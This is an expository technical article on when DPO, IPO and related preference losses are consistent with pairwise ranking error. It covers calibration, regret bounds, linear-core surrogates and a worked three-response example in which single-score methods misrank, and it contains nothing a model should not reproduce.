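# Consistency guarantees for DPO, IPO and related preference losses when the model class is restricted

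## Preference losses and the ranking error they stand in for

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on human comparisons. Raters see a prompt and two responses and choose the one they prefer, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response they choose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. Several related methods, including IPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO, appeared within a year or so.

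The error people care about is ranking the worse response above the better one. That error is hard to minimise directly, so all of these methods instead minimise a smooth function of the model's scores, which is meant to reduce the ranking error too. Statisticians call the study of when this works *consistency*.

### Prompts, pairs and preference probabilities

A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two different responses to it, $y$ and $y'$, and picks one. The label $w$ is $+1$ if the rater picks $y$ and $-1$ if the rater picks $y'$. Raters disagree, so the label is random, and the *preference probability* $\eta(x,y,y')$ is the probability that $w = +1$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute the randomness to which human is asked. If 80 raters in 100 would pick $y$, then $\eta = 0.8$.

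$\eta$ itself is rarely available during training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used a single rater per pair or released only the aggregated label. A pair that split the raters 55 to 45 then looks the same as one on which everyone agreed.

A *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, typically taken after supervised fine-tuning.

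The remaining ingredient is a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and assumes that

$$\eta(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, and the DPO derivation depends on this fact.

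### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has two stages: fit a reward function $r$ to the comparisons, then search for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

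This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the objective rearranges to

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r), \qquad \pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write out the algebra in an appendix.) The first term doesn't involve $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

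Rafailov and colleagues then read the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question for a language model. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is $\beta u$, with

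$$u = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response of a recorded pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity $u$ is the *score difference*: how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. It does not include the factor $\beta$. Under Bradley-Terry the policy's predicted probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(\beta u)$, and maximum likelihood then amounts to minimising the average of

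$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(u) = -\log\sigma(\beta u) = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta u}\big).$$

Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy along the way.

This derivation depends on $\pi_r$ being the optimum. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this holds only if the policy is flexible enough to count as an arbitrary function. They prove that the equivalence between DPO and reward maximisation no longer strictly holds once training brings in constraints such as early stopping or weight decay. The loss can still be minimised, but its justification then has to come from properties of the loss itself, such as consistency.

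### IPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO

IPO (identity preference optimisation), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, starts from the same KL-regularised objective but drops the Bradley-Terry model. A response's reward is instead the probability that it beats a random alternative. By the same algebra, the optimal policy's score difference between two responses is the difference in their win probabilities divided by $\beta$.

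Those win probabilities are unknown, so IPO puts the raw labels in their place. Each comparison enters twice, once in the order (preferred, rejected) with the target $1/\beta$, and once in reverse with the target 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(u-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + u^2\Big] = \Big(u-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss

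$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}(u) = \Big(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

IPO is a regression that pulls every recorded score difference towards $1/(2\beta)$. A large $\beta$ puts that target close to zero and keeps the policy close to the reference.

Papers differ on this target value. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss as $(\beta u - 1)^2$, which has its minimum at $1/\beta$, twice the derived target of $1/(2\beta)$. A table in *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives the target as $\beta/2$, which matches the derivation at $\beta = 1$ but increases with $\beta$ when it should decrease. At $\beta = 0.1$, the derived target is 5 and the table's is 0.05.

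The other two methods need only a line each.

- SLiC-HF: Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the hinge loss $\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$, which is zero once the preferred response leads by $\delta$, plus a cross-entropy term that holds the model near its starting point.
- SimPO: Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep the logistic loss but score a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and subtract a fixed margin $\gamma$ from the score difference.

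Tang and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and the hinge part of SLiC as one general loss with different convex functions, which are logistic for DPO, squared for IPO and hinge for SLiC. We do the same and write $\Phi$ for the convex function.

### The ranking error

Let $h(x,y)$ be any function that scores responses. In DPO it is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and in RLHF it is the reward model. The *ranking error* of $h$ is the probability, over prompts, pairs and labels, that the sign of $h(x,y) - h(x,y')$ disagrees with the recorded preference $w$. If raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta = 0.8$, a model that ranks $y$ first is wrong 20% of the time, and a model that ranks $y'$ first is wrong 80% of the time. No model can get below 20% on that pair, because the raters themselves disagree.

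The convention for ties matters because DPO training usually starts from the reference policy, where $u = 0$ on every pair. Mohri and Zhong set $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 1$, so a tie counts as a vote for whichever response comes first in the pair. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use accuracy instead of error and give ties half credit.

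DPO's ranking error depends only on the sign of $u$. As Wills and colleagues explain, $u > 0$ means that the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, compared with the reference. The policy may still be more likely to produce the rejected response. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 4%, and training moves these to 0.5% and 1%. Then $u = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the pair counts as correctly ranked, although both responses have become rarer and the rejected one is still twice as likely as the preferred one. Conversely, if training moves probabilities of 4% and 1% to 3% and 1%, then $u < 0$ although the preferred response is still more likely. Chen and colleagues measured whether the preferred response has the higher probability outright, and for most of the preference-tuned models they tested in 2024,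 it did on fewer than 60% of pairs.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the ranking error directly, because the error's slope gives no direction for changing the weights. If a small change in the weights flips no pair, the number of misranked pairs stays the same and the slope is zero. Where a pair does flip, the error jumps and the slope is undefined. Other search methods are not an easy alternative, since minimising a target loss of this kind is typically NP-hard, as *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes for classification.

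Training therefore minimises a *surrogate loss* in place of the ranking error. The surrogate is a smooth, or at least continuous, function, here $\Phi$ applied to the score difference.

### One pair in numbers

The table gives the losses for a single recorded pair at four values of the score difference. We set $\beta = 1$, so the IPO target is 0.5.

| Score difference $u$ | DPO loss | IPO loss | Ranking error |
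|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 | tie (½ with half credit) |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 20.25 | 0 |

The ranking error on this pair stops changing once $u$ is positive, but the DPO loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, because $\log(1+e^{-u})$ approaches zero without reaching it. Between $u = 1$ and $u = 5$ it falls by another 0.31. If one response wins every recorded comparison, the loss has no minimum at any finite $u$. The slope does flatten, from −0.73 at $u=-1$ to −0.27 at $u=1$ and −0.007 at $u=5$, so a pair with a large positive $u$ hardly moves the weights.

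The IPO loss, by contrast, rises once $u$ exceeds 0.5, so training pushes larger score differences back down. A correctly ranked pair at $u = 5$ has a loss of 20.25, nine times that of a misranked pair at $u = -1$. The loss is the same at $u = 0$, a tie, as at $u = 1$, a correct ranking. These values assume $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the pair at $u = 5$ has zero loss.

A lower surrogate loss on one pair does not always mean a better ranking of that pair. This alone is little evidence about consistency, which concerns what happens to the ranking error as the average surrogate loss approaches the lowest value it can reach.

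### Hypothesis sets, regret and the question of consistency

The lowest loss that training can reach depends on the *hypothesis set* $H$, the collection of scoring functions or policies available in training. For example, $H$ might contain everything that a given network can express by varying its weights. $H$ is a subset of $H_{\text{all}}$, the set of all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means all functions.

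Write $R(h)$ for the ranking error of $h$ and $R_\Phi(h)$ for its expected surrogate loss. *Regret* is the distance from the best attainable value, and there are two versions of it, depending on who is allowed to compete:

$$\text{within } H:\ R(h) - \inf_{g\in H} R(g), \qquad \text{over all functions}:\ R(h) - \inf_{g\in H_{\text{all}}} R(g).$$

Surrogate regret is defined the same way, with $R_\Phi$ in place of $R$. The literature on restricted classes, such as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), calls the first version estimation error. The second is often called excess risk.

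Regret measured within $H$ can differ greatly from regret measured against all functions. Suppose the data contain only the pair with $\eta = 0.8$, and every model in $H$ scores $y$ between 1 and 2 lower than $y'$, so every model has a ranking error of 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the model with a score difference of −1 has the lowest expected DPO loss in $H$, about 1.11. Its ranking regret and surrogate regret within $H$ are both zero. Against all functions, its ranking regret is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and its surrogate regret is about 0.61, since an unrestricted function can reduce the expected DPO loss to 0.50.

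Regret within $H$ excludes error due to the limits of the class. That seems fairer to the loss, since no choice of $\Phi$ will produce a good ranker if $H$ contains none. But people who use the model are affected by its total error, including the part that a richer class would have removed.

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its regret to zero also drives the ranking regret to zero. If it is consistent, we also want to know how small the surrogate regret must be before the ranking regret is small enough to be useful. We can study consistency over all functions, where only the shape of $\Phi$ and the data matter, or within the hypothesis set that training searches, where the limits of the class matter too.

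## Consistency when any comparison function is allowed

Consistency is easiest to analyse when training can choose any *comparison function*. Such a function gives each prompt and pair of responses $(x,y,y')$ its own value $u(x,y,y')$, which is positive if it ranks $y$ first and negative if it ranks $y'$ first. The values need not come from scores for the individual responses. Preference learning is then binary classification with input $(x,y,y')$ and label $w$, and the ranking error is the share of labels the function gets wrong. Statisticians worked out the consistency theory for binary classification in the early 2000s, and it carries over to DPO and IPO almost unchanged.

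### Bayes consistency and calibration

A surrogate loss is *Bayes consistent* if, for every distribution of prompts, pairs and labels, it is consistent when both regrets are measured over all functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* credits this formulation to Ingo Steinwart's 2007 work. The name refers to the Bayes error, the lowest error any function can have when labels are random. Here that error is the average of $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$.

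Checking a property of every distribution sounds hard, but a free choice of $u$ for each pair makes it much easier. The average loss is lowest when the loss on each pair is lowest, so it is enough to study one pair at a time. If raters prefer $y$ with probability $\eta$, the expected loss on the pair is

$$C_\eta(u) = \eta\,\Phi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-u).$$

A loss is *calibrated* if, for every $\eta \neq 1/2$, a tie or a wrong ranking leaves $C_\eta$ strictly above its lowest value. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) prove in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that calibration and Bayes consistency are equivalent. They also prove that a convex $\Phi$ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

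One direction of the test follows from the slope of $C_\eta$ at $u=0$, which is $(2\eta-1)\Phi'(0)$. If $\eta > 1/2$ and $\Phi'(0)<0$, that slope is negative, so moving $u$ from zero to a small positive value lowers the expected loss. By convexity, no negative $u$ gives an expected loss as low.

The preference losses pass this test. The slope at zero is $-\beta/2$ for DPO, $-1/\beta$ for IPO and $-1$ for the hinge loss in SLiC-HF, as long as its threshold $\delta$ is positive. The IPO loss rises again beyond its target, but this doesn't affect the result because the test depends only on the slope at $u=0$.

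A convex, always decreasing loss can still be inconsistent if it is not differentiable at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2u}$ for $u\le 0$ and $e^{-u}$ for $u>0$. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, its expected value is lowest at $u=0$, so perfect training would leave the two responses tied.

### The best value for each pair under DPO

Calibration guarantees that the best $u$ has the right sign. For DPO we can also find its size. Let $q = \sigma(\beta u)$ be the probability the policy assigns to "$y$ preferred". The expected DPO loss on the pair is

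$$-\eta\log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q),$$

and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\beta(q-\eta)$. This is zero when $q=\eta$, that is, when

$$\beta u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The right-hand side is the *preference log-odds*. The second derivative, $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, is positive, so the solution is the only minimum. With $\eta=0.8$ the log-odds are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so $u\approx 1.39$ at $\beta=1$ and $u\approx 13.9$ at $\beta=0.1$. If raters are unanimous, the log-odds are infinite.

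An unrestricted DPO minimiser therefore recovers the preference probabilities, which is more than correct ranking requires. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, shows that minimising many convex losses also estimates probabilities, and that these losses differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

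### Contextual preference accuracy

Wills and colleagues apply this theory to DPO. They call their half-credit accuracy measure *contextual preference accuracy* (CPA), where "contextual" refers to the comparison with the reference policy. Apart from ties, CPA is one minus the ranking error.

On a single pair, CPA is $\eta$ if $u>0$, $1-\eta$ if $u<0$ and $1/2$ if $u=0$. The highest possible CPA is therefore the average of $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$ over pairs. If half the pairs have $\eta=0.8$ and half have $\eta=0.55$, a perfect ranker has a CPA of only 67.5%.

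The reference policy has $u=0$ on every pair, so half credit for ties gives it a sensible starting CPA of exactly 50% on any dataset. Under the rule $\mathrm{sign}(0)=1$, which Mohri and Zhong use, its score depends on the order in which each record lists the two responses. If the preferred response always comes first, the reference policy has a ranking error of zero before any training.

### The square-root bound for DPO

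Consistency describes only the limit, and in practice training stops short of it. Let the *DPO regret* be the surrogate regret of the DPO loss over all functions. Wills and colleagues prove that, for every comparison function,

$$\text{best CPA} - \text{CPA} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{DPO regret}}.$$

The proof has four steps, and the first three concern a single pair.

1. **Compare the accuracy shortfall with the error in $q$.** If the function ranks the pair correctly, the shortfall is zero. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the shortfall is $|2\eta-1|$, twice the distance from $\eta$ to $1/2$. But then $q$ lies on the other side of $1/2$ from $\eta$, so $|\eta-q|$ is at least that distance. A tie costs half as much, with $q=1/2$. In every case the shortfall is at most $2|\eta-q|$.

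2. **Write the DPO regret as a KL divergence.** The expected loss is lowest at $q=\eta$. Subtracting that lowest value leaves
$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{q} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-q},$$
which is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability $\eta$ and one with probability $q$.

3. **Apply Pinsker's inequality.** For two coins, it states that the KL divergence is at least $2(\eta-q)^2$. To see why, note that the derivative of the divergence with respect to $q$ is $(q-\eta)/(q(1-q))$. Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds $1/4$, the derivative is at least $4(q-\eta)$ in size, and integrating from $\eta$ gives the result. Together with step 1, this bounds the shortfall on the pair by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

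4. **Average over pairs.** The square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average. The average KL divergence is the DPO regret, which gives the bound.

Wills and colleagues present this as a standard result. Zhang's general theorem gives the same constant, $\sqrt2$, for logistic regression.

The bound gives a strong guarantee only if training makes the DPO regret very small. The regret must fall to 0.005 to guarantee a CPA within 10 percentage points of the best, and to 0.00005 to guarantee one within 1 point. Above a regret of 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

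The guarantee also works in only one direction, because a high DPO regret does not imply a bad ranking. Zhang illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. Suppose heads means that the favourite of two responses wins. A policy that gives the favourite a 100% chance of winning ranks the pair correctly but has infinite regret, because the other response occasionally wins. A policy that gives the favourite a 10% chance ranks the pair wrongly but has a regret of about 2.3.

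### The same calculation for IPO

IPO allows a similar argument with less machinery. The following is a calculation from the IPO loss, and it agrees with Zhang's result for least squares after the substitution $v=2\beta u$. On one pair, the expected IPO loss is

$$\eta\Big(u-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+(1-\eta)\Big(u+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \Big(u-\frac{2\eta-1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{\beta^2}.$$

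The last term does not involve $u$. The minimiser is therefore

$$u^* = \frac{2\eta-1}{2\beta},$$

which is positive exactly when raters tend to prefer $y$. So IPO is consistent too. Its minimiser stays between $-1/(2\beta)$ and $1/(2\beta)$, even when raters are unanimous and the DPO minimiser is infinite.

The IPO regret on the pair is $(u-u^*)^2$. If $u$ has the wrong sign or is zero, its distance from $u^*$ is at least $|u^*| = |2\eta-1|/(2\beta)$. The ranking regret on the pair is at most $|2\eta-1|$, and hence at most $2\beta|u-u^*|$. Averaging over pairs with Jensen's inequality gives

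$$\text{ranking regret} \;\le\; 2\beta\sqrt{\text{IPO regret}}.$$

The factor $\beta$ corrects for units, since the IPO loss measures squared distances in $u$ and the target is further away when $\beta$ is small. It does not make a small $\beta$ better. The DPO loss depends on $u$ only through $\beta u$, so its bound needs no such factor.

### The two bounds on one pair

For a pair with $\eta=0.8$, the best value of $u$ when $\beta=0.1$ is 3 for IPO and 13.86 for DPO. The table gives the regrets and resulting bounds at five values of $u$, with half credit for the tie.

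| $u$ | Actual ranking regret | DPO regret | DPO bound | IPO regret | IPO bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.224 | 0.67 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.62 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.57 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 118 | 2.17 |

Each bound is zero at the minimiser of its own loss and can be loose elsewhere, so neither is always better. At the DPO minimiser, for example, the IPO bound is 2.17, which is uninformative, although the ranking is correct.

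The raw regrets are in different units, so it is fairer to compare the factor by which training must reduce each one. Suppose every pair has $\eta=0.8$ and training starts from the reference policy. To guarantee a ranking regret of at most 0.1, DPO must cut its regret from 0.193 to 0.005, a factor of about 39, and IPO must cut its regret from 9 to 0.25, a factor of 36. With unrestricted functions, the two guarantees therefore require similar relative reductions.

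### Where the square root comes from

The square root is not an artefact of Pinsker's inequality. Consider a pair on which raters are almost evenly split, and write $\theta=|2\eta-1|$ for the size of the majority's lead. Misranking the pair costs $\theta$ in ranking error. Near zero, with $u$ measured in the majority's direction, the expected surrogate loss is approximately

$$C_\eta(u) \approx \Phi(0) + \theta\,\Phi'(0)\,u + \tfrac12\Phi''(0)\,u^2.$$

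The middle term rewards a move in the right direction, but only in proportion to $\theta$. The last term penalises any move away from zero. The best compromise lowers the loss by just

$$\frac{\theta^2\,\Phi'(0)^2}{2\,\Phi''(0)},$$

which is $\theta^2/2$ for DPO and $\theta^2/(4\beta^2)$ for IPO. So a model can misrank a near-tie at a cost of $\theta$ in ranking error and only about $\theta^2$ in surrogate loss. If every pair splits raters 51 to 49 and the model ranks all of them very slightly wrong, its DPO regret is about 0.0002 and its ranking regret is 0.02. The bound also gives 0.02.

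Bartlett and colleagues derive the best possible bound for any loss, and the bound has this quadratic form when the loss is smooth with curvature at zero. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that all such losses have the square-root rate. Replacing DPO's logistic function with another function of this kind changes the constant but not the rate.

### When the rate is linear

The square root comes from near-ties, so it disappears if there are none. Suppose every pair has $\eta\ge0.8$ or $\eta\le0.2$. A misranked pair then has a DPO regret of at least 0.193 for a ranking cost of 0.6, and more lopsided pairs have a higher ratio of DPO regret to ranking cost. This gives

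$$\text{ranking regret} \le 3.1\times\text{DPO regret}.$$

The linear bound guarantees a ranking regret of at most 1 percentage point when the DPO regret is at most 0.0032, which is 64 times the threshold under the square-root bound. Suppose a model marginally misranks 1% of pairs, all with $\eta=0.8$, and is perfect on the rest. Its true ranking regret is 0.6 points, which the linear bound matches exactly, while the square-root bound allows up to 6.2 points.

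Bartlett and colleagues cover the cases in between with a low-noise condition that limits how often $\eta$ is close to $1/2$. If the chance of finding $\eta$ within $\varepsilon$ of $1/2$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, their theorem implies a bound that scales as the 2/3 power of the DPO regret. The bound applies without changing the training or knowing how noisy the labels are. But it is hard to check whether preference data meet the condition, since $\eta$ can't be determined from most datasets. The condition could fail, for example, if many pairs contain nearly identical responses.

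The other way to get a linear rate is to change the loss. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and its ranking regret is at most its surrogate regret divided by $\delta$. However, its minimiser is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ on every pair with a clear majority, so it doesn't distinguish a 55–45 split from a 95–5 split. The loss also has a kink at $\delta$, which slows optimisation.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, construct losses that are smooth and still have a linear rate. They join a straight segment around zero to smooth tails. With logistic tails, and $v$ for the comparison value, the loss is

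$$\Phi_{\text{LC}}(v)=\begin{cases}2\log(1+e^{-1-v})+2, & v<-1,\\ 1+2\log2-v, & -1\le v\le1,\\ 2\log(1+e^{1-v}), & v>1.\end{cases}$$

On the straight segment, the expected loss falls at a constant rate of $\theta$ as $v$ moves in the right direction, so it falls by $\theta$ between $v=0$ and $v=1$. Misranking a pair therefore raises the expected surrogate loss by at least as much as it raises the ranking error, so the ranking regret is at most the surrogate regret.

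Ordinary smooth losses have a slow rate because they have curvature at zero, and the linear core removes that curvature. The paper's discussion section gives this explanation, but its introduction incorrectly attributes the slow rate to vanishing curvature at zero.

Mohri and Zhong check the rates exactly on a biased coin whose $\eta$ exceeds $1/2$ by between 0.0001 and 0.1. On a log-log plot of ranking regret against surrogate regret, the slope is 1 for the linear-core loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. If the linear segment runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the constant becomes $1/\tau$, and at $\tau=10^{-5}$ the linear-core loss behaves like the logistic loss over the range they tested. Their other experiments cover image classification and sequence tagging, not preference tuning.

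To achieve the faster rate with $\Phi_{\text{LC}}$, the comparison function has to jump where the majority preference changes. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the minimiser $v^* = 1+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ when $\eta>1/2$, and the same log-odds minus 1 when $\eta<1/2$. Unlike the hinge loss's minimiser, $v^*$ still distinguishes narrow majorities from wide ones. But as a split moves from 49–51 to 51–49, $v^*$ jumps from about −1.04 to 1.04, whereas the logistic loss's minimiser moves only from −0.04 to 0.04. An unrestricted function can make that jump, but one that has to give similar values to similar pairs may not be able to.

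### A free value for every pair

The consistency result relies on being able to set $u$ separately for every prompt and every pair, which ensures that the surrogate regret can reach zero. The square-root bounds hold without this freedom, for any function $u$, including one that a neural network computes.

Without that assurance, the bound can stay above zero even after perfect optimisation. Zhang splits the surrogate regret into the regret of the best function in the class and the further regret from incomplete optimisation, and training can remove only the second. If the best available policy has a DPO regret of 0.02 measured against all functions, the bound cannot guarantee a CPA closer than 20 percentage points to the best. In the earlier example where every model in $H$ prefers the wrong response, the lowest DPO regret in $H$, measured the same way, is 0.61, and the bound is above 1.

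A DPO policy cannot produce every comparison function $u$, because its $u$ is a difference between two scores. Among three responses, the values for two pairs therefore fix the value for the third pair. A real network restricts $u$ further. Mohri and Zhong point out that Bayes consistency provides no guarantee for a restricted hypothesis set.

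## What changes when comparisons must come from a single score

DPO and IPO compare responses through differences of one score, so even the largest network cannot choose $u$ freely for every pair. For any three responses A, B and C to a prompt, the differences satisfy

$$u(A,B)+u(B,C)+u(C,A)=0,$$

since each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by exactly 3. We call this the *triangle condition*.

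Raters' preferences need not satisfy the triangle condition. Let $f$ be the preference log-odds, which unrestricted DPO would recover on every pair. A single score can reproduce all of these values only if $f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)=0$ for every three responses to a prompt. Wills and colleagues measure violations with this sum, the *curl* of the triangle. The *triangle-curl* $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over prompts and random triples of responses. They prove that $\mathcal I=0$ exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

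The cancellation above proves one direction. For the converse, we fix any response $R$ and score each response $y$ by $f(y,R)$, its log-odds against $R$. If the curl of the triangle $(y,y',R)$ is zero, then $f(y,y') = f(y,R)-f(y',R)$, which is a difference of scores.

A cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, breaks the condition, but preferences without a cycle can break it too.

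### Three responses that DPO and IPO put in the wrong order

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time, with all three pairs equally frequent. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, so no ranking does better. A score can represent this order, for example with values 2, 1 and 0.

The percentages, however, do not fit Bradley-Terry. Under that model, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of $1.5\times 99 = 148.5$ to 1, or 99.3% of the time, but raters choose A only 60% of the time. The curl is $0.405+4.595-0.405 = 4.595$.

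For IPO, the best unrestricted score differences are $(2\eta-1)/(2\beta)$, which at $\beta=1$ are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.49 for B over C. No scores have all three differences, so IPO finds the least-squares compromise. With equally frequent pairs, each response's score is the sum of its own targets divided by three:

$$h_A = \frac{0.1+0.1}{3}=0.067,\qquad h_B=\frac{-0.1+0.49}{3}=0.130,\qquad h_C=\frac{-0.1-0.49}{3}=-0.197.$$

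For DPO, setting the derivative with respect to $h_A$ to zero gives

$$\sigma\big(\beta(h_A-h_B)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta(h_A-h_C)\big)=0.6+0.6,$$

and the other two responses give matching equations. In words, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Solving numerically puts B ahead of A by $0.288/\beta$, and A ahead of C by $1.217/\beta$.

| Pair | Raters | DPO prediction | IPO score difference ($\beta=1$) |
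|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 43% | −0.063 |
| A over C | 60% | 77% | 0.263 |
| B over C | 99% | 82% | 0.327 |

Both methods rank B first. The order A, B, C has a ranking error of $(0.4+0.4+0.01)/3 = 0.27$, and the order B, A, C has $(0.6+0.4+0.01)/3\approx 0.337$, so the ranking regret is about 0.067.

Both methods put B first because they rank responses by total win rate, which is $0.6+0.6=1.20$ for A, $0.4+0.99=1.39$ for B and $0.4+0.01=0.41$ for C. For IPO, the score is the total minus 1, divided by $3\beta$. For DPO, a response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, and the predicted totals equal the actual ones. B has the highest total because it beats C 99% of the time, which has no bearing on whether raters prefer B to A. With the other win rates unchanged, B comes first whenever it beats C more than 80% of the time.

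These are the exact minimisers over all score functions, so more data or a bigger network won't help. Their surrogate regret within that class is zero but their ranking regret is 0.067, so neither loss is consistent within the class. The ranking mistake also makes little difference to the DPO loss, whose lowest average rises by only about 0.005 when A is required to score at least as high as B.

The answer also depends on how often people compare each pair. If A against B makes up more than about 49.4% of comparisons and the other two pairs split the rest equally, both methods recover the right order.

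### Older results on convex ranking losses

Search engine researchers faced a similar problem well before language models. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan's *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010) showed that many common surrogate losses are inconsistent for ranking. Their longer paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2013), strengthens the results. In that setting, each training example is a query with a graph of weighted preferences among items, and misordering a pair adds the weight of its edge to the loss.

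The first result there is that a tractable convex surrogate cannot be consistent unless P = NP, because finding the best order is NP-hard in general, whereas algorithms can minimise most convex functions efficiently. That argument relies on hard instances with many items, so it doesn't explain a failure on three responses whose best order is obvious.

In their second, more surprising result, Duchi and colleagues prove that convex pairwise losses, including versions that subtract a margin, can fail even under a *low-noise* condition that makes the best order easy to find. Under this condition, A's net lead over C is at least A's net lead over B plus B's net lead over C, so preferences reinforce each other along every chain. A net lead is the average weight for one item over another, minus the average weight the other way.

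The A, B, C example does not meet this condition, since the leads are 0.2, 0.98 and 0.2. With one binary label per comparison and equally frequent pairs, DPO and IPO would rank the responses correctly under low noise. If X beats Y, the condition ensures that X does at least as well as Y against every other response, so X also has the higher total. DPO and IPO can therefore fail under low noise only when pairs carry unequal weight. Without low noise, they can fail even when the weights are equal, as the example shows.

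In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012), Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for two standard search metrics, Average Precision and Expected Reciprocal Rank. They also proved a result for pairwise disagreement, which *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) describes as showing that no convex surrogate is calibrated if it gives each of $r$ items one score and sorts by score. The 2014 paper adds that a calibrated convex surrogate for this loss needs at least $r(r-1)/2-2$ outputs, whatever rule turns them into a ranking. Ten items form 45 pairs and require at least 43 outputs, so the model needs nearly one output per pair.

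These theorems require a loss to work for every distribution of preference graphs. When the distributions have more structure, a single score can be enough. The best-known case is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Gao and Zhou's *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) proves that the logistic and exponential losses are consistent for AUC, and that a pairwise form of calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency.

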